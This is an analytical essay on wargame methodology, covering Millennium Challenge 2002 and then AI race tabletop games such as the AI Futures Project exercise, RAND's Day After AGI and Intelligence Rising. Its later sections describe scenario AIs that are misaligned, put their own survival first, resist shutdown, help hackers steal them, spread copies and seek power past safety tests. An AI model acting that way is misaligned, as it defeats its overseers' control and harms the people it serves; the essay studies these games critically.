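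It is unclear how many ships were lost because of the faults. When a reporter asked Kernan about Van Riper's statement that cruise missiles had caused most of the losses, Kernan said he had not had a chance to assess what happened, and called the missing defences "a possibility". Cash confirmed that there were "modeling anomalies" but gave no numbers. Naval Gazing bases most of its argument on the two faults, but its author concedes that the official report does not attribute the fleet's loss to them, and that he found at least three conflicting accounts.

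The naval expert's re-count in Van Riper's report is the only attempt to measure the effect of a fault. When the expert allowed for the interceptors' failure against air-launched missiles, only one ship, the Antietam, came off his list.

This is good evidence that missiles from aircraft did little of the damage, but much weaker evidence about Kernan's two faults. The expert kept all the hits by missiles launched from the shore and from ships, without estimating how many a working defence would have stopped, and he did not move the fleet back over the horizon. He may not have been correcting the same problem, since Kernan's operators switched the defences off on purpose, while Van Riper describes a limitation nobody had recognised.

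Kernan's explanation of the ships' position works better for the carrier than for the amphibious ships. One reporter reminded Cash that the Navy said it wanted to be able to fight in crowded coastal waters, and asked whether the exercise had tested exactly that. Cash doubted it, though he granted that the staff should perhaps have anticipated some of what happened. But the reporter had a point, because although a carrier can often stay far out to sea, amphibious ships have to approach the coast where they will land troops. One such group had passed through the Strait of Hormuz on the morning of the strike.

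Some critics go further and say Van Riper took advantage of the game. The blog Naval Gazing argues that safety rules confine a carrier to a small area in most exercises, which lets an opposing commander guess where it is, and that Van Riper almost certainly used something similar. Van Riper writes that technicians had cut his computer's links to Blue's data and put filters on Red's workstations to hide Blue's true positions. The blog also repeats, without citing a supporting document, naval analyst Stuart Slade's claim that Van Riper made the attacking forces appear out of nowhere and that his boats would have sunk under the weight of their own missiles. Bell had more reason than anyone to feel cheated, but he told Zenko that Van Riper had done exactly what he was supposed to do.

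### What Blue's staff missed

The faults in the ship models cannot explain why Blue's staff failed to see the attack coming, because that failure came before Red fired anything. Cash told reporters that the operational net assessment was "supposed to allow us to see all, know all", but "obviously, it failed". He and his colleagues had wondered before the strike why Blue's staff had not worked out what Red was doing.

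Van Riper quotes an intelligence assessment dated 15 July that contained warning signs. The analysts noted that Red's aircraft were still practising over water in groups, and thought this looked like training to make missiles from aircraft and from the surface reach one important American ship at almost the same moment. Red did something close to this twelve days later. Van Riper adds that the assessment database described Red's use of couriers and other substitutes for radio, yet Blue seemed to go on relying on its ability to intercept electronic messages.

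Van Riper, who distrusted the concept, and Cash, whose directorate had developed it, agree that it failed when Blue most needed it. This is the best-supported conclusion people have drawn from the exercise.

The cause is harder to determine. Cash thought Bell had picked up his own suspicion of an attack from the new communications network, which let commanders talk to each other at almost any hour. But the staff had to use the new tools while following their old planning procedures. They were also rushed, because the headquarters that had been preparing for the exercise, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, left for Afghanistan in June, and Kernan turned to Bell's III Corps with less than two weeks to spare. By Zenko's account, the final report attributed much of the failure to Blue's habit of sticking to familiar American tactics. We can't tell from one run how much of the failure came from the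 new tools and how much from a rushed staff with old habits.

### Would a real fleet have sunk?

The exercise is only weak evidence that Red's attack would have destroyed a real American fleet. That conclusion depends on the ships being where the Navy would have put them and on their defences working, and Kernan denied both. It also depends on the models having calculated the missile hits correctly and on a second run ending in much the same way, but nobody seems to have published a second run.

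Some features of the design worked against Red. Control had forbidden Red to lay mines or fire on the ships as they arrived, and Van Riper complained that the models handled some of his weapons badly, which made his air defences easier to destroy. In a more accurate simulation, many of the ships might have survived, or Red might have sunk some of them earlier by other means, so the number sunk is close to useless as a forecast.

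The attack was still worth knowing about whatever the first score was, and analysts could have studied Red's plan with better models. Bell called the exercise a "watershed" for red teaming, the practice of using a group to attack one's own plans as an enemy would, and estimated that he later set up at least 20 red teams in Europe and Korea. Blue's success against Red's later attacks is poor evidence that it had solved the problem, because control was restricting Red by then.

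### The concepts after 29 July

After the exercise's controllers took over Red's command, any Blue success could have come from the new concepts or from the controllers' intervention, and it is seldom possible to tell which from the record. Van Riper found it "difficult to see how any scripted event could be used to assess the concepts".

Others were less careful about claiming validation. Anderson and Dilegge recall that Kernan's deputy declared the concepts "validated", and say this drove Van Riper to go public. SIGNAL, a trade magazine, reported that the exercise had "tested and validated" joint and service concepts. Myers, the command's own analyst, wrote of "significant progress in validating several new concepts" in an article that does not mention the sunk fleet.

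Lieutenant General William Hobbins, who led Blue's air forces, said that stealth aircraft had managed to "kick down the door" of Red's air defences, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. But control had exposed those defences on 29 July for Blue to bomb. Hobbins's aircraft may have destroyed some of them without this help, since control's message that afternoon listed two types of missile battery as already dead. For the rest, nobody can tell whether Blue succeeded because of stealth or because of control's help.

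Kernan's recommendations were more modest than the talk of validation. He sent only two of the four main concepts to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the Pentagon body that reviews what the forces need. These were the standing joint force headquarters, a permanent team that a commander can build a larger staff around, and the joint interagency coordination group, which connects a military command to civilian departments. He held back effects-based operations, which "ain't ready yet", and operational net assessment, because the tools to support it did not exist.

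Kernan held back the two concepts that depended most on predicting an enemy, which is the best evidence against the idea that the command rigged the exercise simply to approve everything it had invented. But he had not lost faith in them, and he told the same reporters that effects-based operations would become the way the nation fights. The exercise had given him little reason to think so. Cash sounded more chastened. Two years earlier he had imagined a "smart box" that would take in a problem and put out courses of action, but he now thought the method depended much more on education, discussion and judgement.

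The two concepts that Kernan did send forward had better evidence behind them, because they concerned how Blue organised itself. He said that Bell's staff, joined by 55 specialists from the standing headquarters, did in days what used to take weeks or months. A communications system that cost about $500,000 kept Bell in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders for all but about 15 minutes of a cross-country flight in a C-17. Control's orders to Red have little bearing on these results. Van Riper accepted this, and left technical and procedural initiatives out of his verdict because Red's staff could not observe them. The conditions were still easier than in real life, because the command had given everyone the same hardware and software.

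The exercise hardly tested Blue's propaganda and other information operations. Van Riper saw only a few simple leaflets and broadcasts. Control's staff told him afterwards that Blue had produced many more, which for some reason never reached Red. Kernan said that such operations take time to work, so his staff sometimes had to assume some progress and judge whether the desired effect would have followed.

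### Six rules for the next game

In 2015, Anderson and Dilegge drew six rules from the exercise and wrote that the command had broken every one.

1. Never mix a discussion game, an experiment and a live exercise, because too many things will vary at once.
2. Never let the people whose concept is under test run the game.
3. Never let them run the analysis either.
4. Never claim that a single wargame has validated anything.
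5. Make a major game part of a programme that lasts at least a year, and try out its design in smaller events first.
6. Be wary of contractors who work for the concept's developers, and of people who use the game to promote pet projects.

Both men had worked on teams that challenged the command's ideas, so they were not neutral, but the officials' own statements support several of the rules. The fleet ended up close to shore because the command had tied a simulation to a live exercise. Cash told reporters that his directorate had developed the concepts and his office had also designed the experiment. Nobody outside that chain of command was responsible for protecting an unwelcome result.

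The case is weaker for the third and fifth rules. According to Anderson and Dilegge, the command never released an independent analysis, but it admitted in its own final report that it had scripted the ending. Myers counts 23 workshops and 16 smaller experiments in preparation for the exercise. Anderson and Dilegge complain instead that the command ignored this work, including a rehearsal in which Van Riper led a thinking and adaptive Red.

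Their fourth rule also applies to Red's victory. They accept that a series of games can discredit a bad concept, but Red attacked an intact fleet only once, before the exercise's controllers intervened.

### The exercise's reputation

People began drawing lessons from the story almost at once. In September 2002 the New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof took one for the coming war in Iraq: "Hubris kills." Malcolm Gladwell's *Blink* (2005), a popular book about intuition, praised Van Riper for creating the conditions for "successful spontaneity" and quick decisions. The sunk fleet is weaker evidence for that praise than readers would suppose, because any commander would have done better against ships that were in the wrong place with some of their defences off, though Van Riper may well deserve it.

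Zenko wanted to correct these versions, which he thought gave only Van Riper's point of view. He argues that the exercise was bound to run into trouble because of Congress's demands, widespread misunderstanding of its aims and frequent shifts in lines of authority. He also finds that both sides had preconceptions. Van Riper wanted to win outright and expose the concepts' weaknesses, while the command and the defense secretary's office were determined to validate them. Zenko nevertheless concludes that the exercise was highly useful, because it left people with the opposite impression from the one its sponsors had intended. That is a fair judgement of its influence, but he leaves out the shipping lanes and the disabled defences, so even his account makes Red's victory look more convincing than it was.

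The release of Van Riper's report in 2024 brought new evidence, most of it about the scripting, but the press coverage returned to the fleet's defeat. Jones wrote that the defeat foreshadowed the challenges the United States would face in Iraq in 2003. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had asked Kernan at the time what he had learned that might apply to Iraq, so the link is more than hindsight. It is still loose, because Iraq made no comparable attack on the American fleet, and the worst of the fighting for US forces came from an insurgency after Baghdad had fallen.

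Shorter retellings have also kept details that the report contradicts. Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, from 2019, gives Kernan some credit for his 36-hour problem but attributes the loss of nineteen ships to speedboats packed with explosives, though Van Riper gave the small boats almost no credit. According to the headline of National Security Journal's *'Sir, Our Aircraft Carrier Battle Group Was Destroyed'*, the game "Proved the U.S. Military Is Vulnerable". One attack on a misplaced fleet does not prove this, though the command also had no good grounds for saying that the exercise validated its concepts.

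## Starting scenarios and role briefs in AI race games

When play began in 2002, Blue's fleet was already in the Gulf, and Red's players had no control over that starting position. AI race games also start in the middle of events. Before the first move, the designers choose the date, which company or country leads and by how much, and how fast AI will improve. They either decide whether the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, or leave that to a die roll. They also choose which actors get a player and what each actor wants.

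Any one of these choices can determine a game's outcome. For example, if a treaty takes a year to negotiate and the scenario leaves nine months, the treaty will fail no matter who is playing.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project has published the starting scenario for its wargame, and some players have described their games, so outsiders can follow much of the exercise from the opening to the result.

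The AI Futures Project's *About Us* explains why its game starts in April 2027, just after China has stolen the leading US company's AI. The designers consider this the last moment in their story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". They doubt that governments will intervene in a major way before a company automates the work of a research engineer, or that any company will soon have security good enough to keep China out. They expect governments to consider extreme moves after April 2027.

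That is a sensible place to start a game about decisions in a crisis. But every run begins after governments have let the early years go by and a company has failed to protect its most valuable secret, so the game is not evidence that either will happen.

The opening is based on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, in which a fictional US company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals. In the story's mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, and its best company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. A game based on this story therefore starts with one dominant American company and a China that is short of chips.

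The starting year matters less. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog, project director Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an explosion in AI capabilities from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing. The team kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely year, and because "it would be annoying to change". The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertised a version of the game that opens in January 2028, with an AI that works like a remote employee.

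The speed of progress has more influence on the result. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, played in one run and described it in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025). The AI in his game improved at the pace of *AI 2027*, in which AI goes during 2027 from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming every human at every task. The AI Futures Project calls this pace roughly its median guess and thinks the change could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. At the slow end, one year of progress in the game would take five years in reality, which is longer than a US president's term. A government that seems far too slow in the game might then have time to hold hearings, pass a law and amend it.

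The exercise takes about four hours and works for eight to fourteen people. Adler played with about a dozen others, including people playing the US president and the president's chief of staff, and a man who played the whole AI safety community. In the Montréal version, the roles are the US government, a leading AI company, China, the press and public, and the AIs. The company role is split between its leadership and its safety team. This guarantees that somebody inside the company has the job of arguing for caution, whereas a real company might not have such a person or might ignore them. There is no role for a second American company, so the facilitator, who plays the rest of the world, has to supply the pressure from domestic rivals.

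Most role briefs are loose. The Montréal organisers ask each participant to act "as that actor realistically would, given its knowledge and incentives". The person playing the AI company therefore has to decide what a real chief executive wants, and her choices reflect what she believes about chief executives.

The AI's player gets firmer instructions. Adler, who played the AI, began by rolling dice to determine his character's values. He got an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity if it had to choose. The character became more capable every round, including at training its successors. The facilitator, who in Adler's game came from the *AI 2027* team, settles disputes by making a ruling or rolling dice.

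In the written scenario, OpenBrain's system Agent-4 is always misaligned and schemes against the company. Rolling dice for the AI's values keeps the game's designers from deciding in advance that every AI will be dangerous, but someone still has to decide what each roll means. Suppose that four faces of a die stand for a misaligned AI and two for an obedient one. Over thirty games, about twenty would start with a misaligned AI. A report that AI turned out misaligned in two-thirds of games would then only restate the odds the designer chose.

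The player still has to decide how to act on the goals in the brief. In one tabletop exercise, the designers made all the AIs misaligned, but the players in those roles refused to build a much smarter successor because they doubted the AIs could control it.

The AI Futures Project lists how its runs tend to end. Most reach superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The other endings vary more, and the designers influence some more than others.

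| What happens | What the designers supply | What the players can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, in most runs | The speed of AI progress and a late start | Whether to slow down or stop |
| An AI that follows human intentions in some runs and is misaligned in others | The possible goals and the dice | How the AI pursues its goals, and how hard people look for trouble |
| Cyberattacks, in every run | A successful theft by China before the first turn | Whom to attack, and when |
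| An invasion of Taiwan in some runs, and a world war in a few | A close race and China's shortage of chips | Whether to use force |

The invasion is the most interesting of these as evidence about choices. If runs with the same opening sometimes end in an invasion and sometimes do not, something during play must have made the difference, though it could just as easily be a dice roll or a facilitator's ruling as a player's decision. The cyberattacks are much weaker evidence, because one side has already profited from stealing when the game opens.

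### A cautious America and a cautious China

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, played in two AI Futures games that differed mainly in which government took the danger seriously.

The first game used a scenario similar to one called "Plan A". The US executive was far more competent and far more worried about catastrophe than the players expect the real one to be, and it led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The humans paused and won easily. In the second game, "Optimal China", China had these qualities and regarded both human extinction and American dominance through AI as unacceptable. The AI companies, the safety community and Europe behaved as their players expected the real ones to, and the AIs won easily.

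The contrast shows how a role brief can shape a game. The brief in the first game supplied an American government that understood the risk, could act on it and wanted a pause. Many people who work on AI policy would say that getting such a government is the hard part. The players still had to get other countries to agree, so the game was about whether a determined America could arrange a pause. It provides little evidence about whether America would want one.

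Kwa attributes the difference to what each country could expect if talks failed. If the United States offers a pause and China refuses, the United States will probably win the race, at some risk that its AI takes over. China would lose the race, so it should accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In the first game, China could not even get economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. A cautious China has much less to bargain with, because even if it leads in safety and puts all its resources into catching up on computing power, it has nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that do not fear an AI takeover.

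This argument is more useful than the score because it doesn't depend on who played, and people can check parts of it outside the game, such as the size of America's lead in computing power. But it relies on the second game's premise that the US government cares little about a takeover. If both governments were worried, China would not need to bargain for American consent in the same way.

The two games are a very weak test of the brief, though. Different people played them, and a bolder group might have done better with China. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively and wanted to try again, with China pushing for a deal earlier. The AI's player also drew the AI's goals from a set that included aligned, misaligned and mixed ones. The AI in the second game sought power within some ethical limits, and a different draw could have given the humans an easier opponent.

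Chance alone could produce the same pattern. If the brief made no difference and humans won half of all games, they would still have a one-in-four chance of winning with the cautious America and losing with the cautious China. To learn whether the brief caused the difference, the organisers would have to give each brief to several groups and keep the AI's goals the same.

Another explanation Kwa offers, unrelated to who was cautious, is that play began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to act. If each turn covers one to three months, as in the Montréal version, China's players had three to nine turns to work out a position, find allies, make an offer and respond if the Americans turned it down. A China that started two years earlier could have built more data centres or spent longer looking for allies. The game may therefore show only that a cautious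 China cannot stop the race when it starts nine months before superintelligence.

The games also depended on how persuasive the AIs were assumed to be. In the second game, the AIs gained influence early because everyone important needed an AI adviser and the AIs exploited conflicts between people. Kwa was not sure that real AIs would be as persuasive. A player of another AI tabletop game also concluded that much had depended on assumptions about the technology, above all about when abilities such as superhuman persuasion arrived.

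The second game raised a question worth investigating at real developers. The American companies tested their AI for safety but mainly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, so they missed that it was seeking power in less obvious ways. Kwa did not know of good tests for power-seeking or persuasion. Researchers can examine directly whether real companies' tests have the same gap. The game gave them a reason to look, but the companies in it missed the problem partly because the AI's goals led it to act in ways their tests didn't cover.

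### Advising a president

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, the players act as senior US officials on a committee of the National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players recommend what the president should do about a sudden crisis involving AI. They do not compete to build anything.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one such crisis. A session takes two hours, needs no preparation and is meant for ten to sixteen people. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months ahead, and participants assume that politics and technology have otherwise changed little. In the first of two turns, a huge cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the story, participants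 learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, are spreading through the world's computers and have begun taking over factories.

The RAND team wrote both turns in advance and deliberately chose a loss of control over AI as the danger to explore. It also gave participants a set of possible courses of action, which it adjusted slightly between runs to sharpen the discussion. The rogue agents will be there in the second turn however good the officials' advice is in the first. The sessions are therefore close to the borderline of the definition of a wargame used so far, in which players' decisions change later events. RAND has called them both games and exercises.

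This hardly matters for RAND's purpose. The team wanted to know which questions officials would ask, which capabilities they would wish they had, and which plans to write before a crisis. In all four runs, participants tried to work out who had attacked, because the right responses to different attackers conflicted. If China was responsible, they wanted to deter it from moving on Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. The question was prominent partly because the designers withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn. But the two responses would also conflict in an actual attack, and a government can prepare for that.

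Smith and colleagues present the four runs as a source of issues and ideas. They say they will need many more runs of a scenario before they can judge which policies are best.

Such a game cannot show how a developer would behave, because developers are not among the main actors. Participants in the Robot Insurgency runs noted that most AI talent works in the private sector and that the government might need partnerships with AI companies to understand the attack, but nobody in the game had to persuade a chief executive to cooperate. A real company might send its best engineers immediately, or it might consult its lawyers first. The officials also only advised the president, so the exercise does not show whether a president would have followed their advice.

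*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, a RAND report, describes another exercise, in which a company has a larger part. In the first turn, participants learn that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on achieving artificial general intelligence within twelve months. In the second, a leading US company announces that it has passed a threshold it regards as general intelligence and asks the government for direct support. The six runs can show how people playing officials respond to such a request, but they aren't evidence that a company would make one, because the designers wrote the request and gave it to every group.

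RAND's exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France used the same method, with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing Cabinet members in each country. Their participation makes the discussions a better guide to how governments would act, but not to how companies would.

### Starting a game from the results of earlier games

The AI Futures Project used tabletop exercises to help write *AI 2027*, and it now uses *AI 2027* as the starting scenario for new ones. The evidence from these exercises could therefore be partly circular.

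Players in early games imagine how a race might go, and the writers might add the ideas that impress them to the scenario. Later players could then read the scenario before they come, start from a moment in its plot, and may have a colleague of the writers as their facilitator. If their game ends much as the scenario does, the agreement looks like confirmation, but the players may only be repeating ideas from the earlier games.

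It is hard to measure how much tabletop exercises shaped *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project writes on the scenario's main page that about 25 exercises informed it, while its *About Us* page credits "more than a dozen", with hundreds of participants. The scenario's influence on later games is easier to see. The Montréal organisers recommend it as background reading, and Adler's facilitator came from the *AI 2027* team.

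The circularity is only partial, however. The writers based their forecast up to the end of 2026 heavily on trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, which did not come from players. They mention what they learned from the exercises most directly in a passage about October 2027, where they had to guess the strategies of AIs more capable than people. Since the game opens in April 2027, earlier games probably influenced its starting position less than they influenced the endings. Even so, that date falls after the point at which the writers say their uncertainty rises sharply.

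The circularity most weakens claims about how the race ends. A player who has read about an AI that pretends to be loyal while designing a successor that will be loyal to it will easily think of that plan, and so will the facilitator who has to judge whether it works. The organisers could test how much this matters by running the game with players who have not read the scenario and a facilitator from outside the project.

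Other groups have started games from the same material, so a reader who treats their results as independent may count the same assumptions several times. Contrary Research built a game for five teams in a world inspired by *AI 2027*, with an AI as the game master and no dice. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a three-hour, four-round game in Warsaw in September 2025, in which 19 leaders of the animal movement explored how fast AI progress might affect their cause.

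The Warsaw organisers adapted the AI Futures exercise, with early guidance from the project, but wrote a new opening set in January 2029. J. D. Vance's administration governed the United States, and China was promoting an AI system for raising caged chickens at home and in Africa. Participants played meat companies, campaigners and funders as well as governments and AI companies. After the second round, the organisers announced that US companies had developed artificial general intelligence. The players agreed to pause AI development, but the pause soon collapsed, and by the end the United States and China were close to war. Sentient Futures reports that all its runs moved towards such a conflict.

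People who campaign for animals also escalated when they played, which is some evidence that the escalation did not depend on one group of players. The real rivalry may be so strong that most people in these positions would escalate, or the games may share a design that pushes players to escalate, with two hostile powers, very little time and an AI breakthrough that arrives on schedule. Repeating the game cannot show which explanation is right as long as every version keeps these features. The organisers said the game was not a prediction, and that next time they might force more of the players' actions to be about animals and fewer about the AI race.

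### If this, what then?

A game can still reasonably start from an unlikely or one-sided scenario. Governments plan for earthquakes without knowing when one will come, and a planner can reasonably ask what would happen if China stole an American company's best model in April 2027. The answer can be useful even to someone who thinks the theft improbable, provided that whoever reports the answer also says that the game assumed the theft.

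A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose we somehow knew that a company would break a treaty in 80% of cases if it was nine months from superintelligence, and in 20% of cases otherwise. Suppose also that the chance of a treaty coming that late was 10%. The overall chance of a breach would be 0.1 × 80% plus 0.9 × 20%, or 26%. Someone who ran the game only for the late treaty and reported that companies break treaties 80% of the time would be wrong by a factor of three, without having made a mistake inside the game. (A share of runs is not a real probability in any case, because the players are not the real companies.)

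The condition has to include anything in the opening or the briefs that could have produced the result. Take the invented company from earlier, whose brief states that investors will replace a chief executive who falls behind. If the result is reported as "In three games out of four, a chief executive who expected to lose her job for falling behind broke the treaty", readers can check whether real investors have that power and whether they would use it. Readers told only that "Companies broke the treaty in three games out of four" would not know to check this, and might apply the result to real companies.

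Designers can also change one condition and see what follows. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) tries this in a written story, without players. OpenBrain has two American competitors only one month behind it, and Agent-4 resists when the company tries to shut it down. The plot then departs sharply from *AI 2027*. Agent-4, which is misaligned, helps Chinese hackers steal it, allies with China's leading AI and later spreads copies of itself to governments around the world. The project said it kept the timeline the same because changing too many things at once "would muddy the analysis".

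It did change some others. Alignment is slightly easier in the new story, the US government responds somewhat more competently, and AI is more persuasive. Most of these changes resemble differences, or possible differences, between Kwa's two games, so the new story cannot show exactly how much the closer race contributed. It does show that the same organisation expects a very different race when it starts from different assumptions about the size of a lead and the conduct of one AI.

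A starting condition can also be so strong that it leaves the players nothing to decide. If the brief commits the US president to signing a pause, her signature is not a finding, even if the organisers report the brief honestly. The "Plan A" game avoided this problem because other countries could still have refused. Its result is best described as the outcome of one game in which an unusually worried and capable American government sought a pause and the other players agreed.

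## How AI race games decide what happens

Every move in an AI race game needs a ruling. If the team playing China announces that it has broken into an American company's computers and copied its best model, somebody has to decide whether the theft worked. The several ways of deciding differ in how much an outsider can later learn about why the game went as it did.

### Ways of ruling on a move

A fixed rule is the easiest to inspect. Each team might have a score for cyber power, with a theft succeeding whenever the attacker's score is higher. Anyone with the rulebook can see why the theft worked, but not necessarily where the scores came from. *Rule Areas*, a set of notes for a 2020 wargaming course in Canberra, gives the example of the board game Normandy '44, which rates one Canadian armoured regiment at 3 for combat strength. Designers can use records of real battles to debate such a rating,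 but they have to predict the ratings for weapons that nobody has used in war. Even for morale, which everyone agrees matters, there is little guidance on "where to set the needle on the dial". Nobody has finished a race to superintelligence, so most of the important numbers in an AI race game are similar guesses.

A computer model is a large collection of fixed rules. It can track thousands of units and treat them consistently, but the players usually see only the results. In Millennium Challenge 2002, operators had switched off the simulated ships' defences, and a list of ships sunk would not have shown this. Naval War College staff wrote in War on the Rocks that more technology does not necessarily make a game's analysis more rigorous.

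Some organisers now use language models to help adjudicate. *From Strategy to Code*, from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, describes tests of an AI in this role. It was good at teaching the rules but poor at applying them accurately, though it improved considerably when the designers rewrote the rules in a structured format. In another test, the AI produced a coherent story while making serious procedural errors. Someone reading a report of that game could easily miss the errors because the story would still make sense.

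Expert judgement can handle a move that no rulebook foresaw. In one version, called free Kriegsspiel after the Prussian wargame, the two sides explain their plans to an umpire, who decides what happens from historical precedent, experience, debate and his own judgement, according to *Use Free Kriegsspiel Rules*. The umpire can explain his rulings if asked, but they depend on his unwritten beliefs about how the world works, and another umpire might have ruled differently.

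Structured argument puts more of the reasoning on the table. In a matrix game, a player states what she wants to do, what she expects to happen and why it should work. The other players give reasons why it might fail, and the facilitator weighs the two sides, often by turning them into odds for a dice roll. A note-taker can record the arguments, which makes the ruling easier to criticise later. A confident speaker may still get better odds than her plan deserves, and nobody will challenge an assumption that the whole room shares. (Gruetzemacher and colleagues use the name differently, for games in which tables of numbers compare the teams' resources.)

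Dice represent luck and things nobody knows. They stop the facilitator from simply choosing a winner, but somebody has to set the odds, and published accounts seldom include them. Without the odds, readers can't tell whether a catastrophe in the game had a 10% or a 90% chance of happening.

Most games mix these methods. The UK Ministry of Defence's handbook, quoted in *Defence wargaming handbook [excerpt]* (2017), classes adjudication as rigid, semi-rigid, free or minimal. In minimal adjudication, players largely agree on results among themselves. According to the handbook, role play pushes a game strongly towards the free end. AI race games consist largely of role play and deal with events on which there is almost no data. In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) goes further than the Ministry's warning about dominant adjudicators, arguing that the usual methods break down on novel problems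 of this kind, mainly because designers treat adjudicators as impartial. He had information warfare and regional nuclear war in mind, but his argument applies at least as well to an AI race.

### The rules of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is the AI race game whose rules outsiders can study most closely. It began as free role play, in which an expert facilitator narrated the result of every move. The designers later wrote down the teams' powers, the research options and the ways of resolving actions. CSER explains that this made runs more consistent and let people with less expertise run them. The description below combines the designers' papers with *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce players to the game, so details may differ between versions. (A 2026 documentary, also called *Intelligence Rising*, follows a wargame that the British Council (2026)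 credits to Marc Warner, who is not among the designers Gruetzemacher and colleagues name.)

A run normally has four teams, two governments and two companies. On the slides they are the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. A round lasts about half an hour and represents two years, and a run has four to six rounds.

Each team has four scores: hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power (hacking and defence against it) and budget (money). Each round, a team uses up some of these scores to take two actions, at least one of which must be public. The team also has AI researchers, called "talent", and must assign all of them to projects.

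The projects come from a technology tree, a chart showing which discoveries a team needs before it can attempt others. The online version has two branches, one for AI that models language and the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex surroundings. An early discovery on the slides, a general language model, gives the team that makes it one more unit of talent. It also unlocks a writing product, which adds to the budget, and automated propaganda, which adds to soft power.

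The fourth level of the tree has two systems that would transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this game means an AI that pursues goals of its own accord. The other is comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a collection of AI tools that could together do the same work without being a single agent.

A team wins by safely developing either system. It can also win by getting one of its four scores three points above the next highest and holding that lead for a full turn. Everyone loses if someone develops a transformative system without enough safety measures, or if a shared score for global stability falls to zero.

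### One turn

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a secret Chinese cyber operation to infiltrate Alphabet and copy its research as a typical move. The example that follows uses the game's procedure with invented numbers.

The turn starts with negotiation. China's players talk to Tencent's, while the American players try to persuade Alphabet's to share their safety research. Then every team commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen. China uses its public action to pay for chip factories and its secret action for the operation. Alphabet's players use their actions to recruit and lobby. They assign three of their five researchers to the next language technology and two to safety.

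The facilitator now resolves all the moves together. For research, she rolls one six-sided die for each researcher on a project, and a 5 or 6 counts as a success. If one success is enough, Alphabet's three researchers have about a 70% chance of making their discovery (1 − (2/3)³).

The cyber operation requires more judgement, because the players made it up. Suppose the facilitator allows China four dice for the cyber power it has committed. If she decides that one success is enough, the operation works about 80% of the time. If she thinks Alphabet's security is good and requires two successes, it works only about 41% of the time. Either ruling would look reasonable to the people in the room, and the result would appear to come from the dice in both cases.

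The facilitator tells China's players privately that their theft succeeded, then announces Alphabet's discovery to everyone. Alphabet receives the benefit printed on the card. If the benefit is another researcher, Alphabet rolls an extra die every turn from then on. Alphabet's players start the next round thinking they are comfortably ahead, and may decide they can use a turn on safety. China's players know that the lead has gone. A report might later record that "China stole Alphabet's research". The players decided to steal, but the facilitator set the odds and the technology tree determined what the stolen work was worth.

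### The roll for safety

When a team is ready to deploy AGI or CAIS, another roll determines whether the system is safe. Teams can improve their chances by researching safety technologies first. Often more than one team is ready to deploy on the last turn, and each then rolls separately. If any system is unsafe, Gruetzemacher and colleagues write, the final story "does not go well".

The designers' paper and the players' slides do not give the odds, so this example uses an invented probability of 0.8 that any one team's system is safe. If *k* teams deploy and one failure spoils the ending, the chance of a good ending is 0.8^*k*, which is 0.80 for one team, 0.64 for two and 0.51 for three. The chance falls even though every team is equally careful, so the finding that races end badly follows partly from the rule that one failure spoils the ending.

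Other rules would give very different endings from the same play. The table keeps *p* at 0.8 throughout.

| How the facilitator settles the ending | One team deploys | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rolls, and one unsafe system spoils the ending | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| One roll covers every system | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Separate rolls, and one safe system is enough | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

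Each row reflects a belief about AI that some serious people hold. The game's own rule makes sense if a single misaligned system could do irreparable damage and if one team's success at safety reveals little about another's. A single roll would make more sense if safety depended mostly on how hard the technical problem is, or if all the teams used the same methods. The last row would make sense if safe AIs would contain the unsafe ones. Anyone who cites the game's bad endings as a warning about races is relying on the beliefs behind the game's own rule, and should be ready to argue for them separately.

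The players' choices matter too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues find that companies approaching the top of the tree tend to ignore safety until the very end, or try to get governments to pay for it. If that haste cut *p* to 0.6, the chance of a good ending with three teams would drop further, from 0.51 to 0.22. The players' neglect of safety would cause this drop, but the designers still decide how much a missing safety technology lowers *p*. Even if everyone keeps a treaty and waits for strong evidence of safety, the facilitator typically still rolls a die for the ending.

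Another result from the same stage of the game is better evidence about the players. In almost every run, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the chance to wait, and no team delayed because of an imminent safety concern. The players could have accepted, but the rules gave them reasons not to. A team that waits on the last turn has no later turn in which to benefit, and a rival may win. A real company, by contrast, could put off a launch by six months and still exist afterwards. The American player in one online run complained that either one party could win or everyone could lose, and wanted a version with a shared victory.

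The victory conditions probably contribute to another recurring ending, in which the side that is behind attacks the leader to stop it from building superintelligence. A real government might also see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its survival, but in the game it threatens the player's chance of winning too, so it is hard to tell which threat led the player to attack.

### Rules that apply to one side

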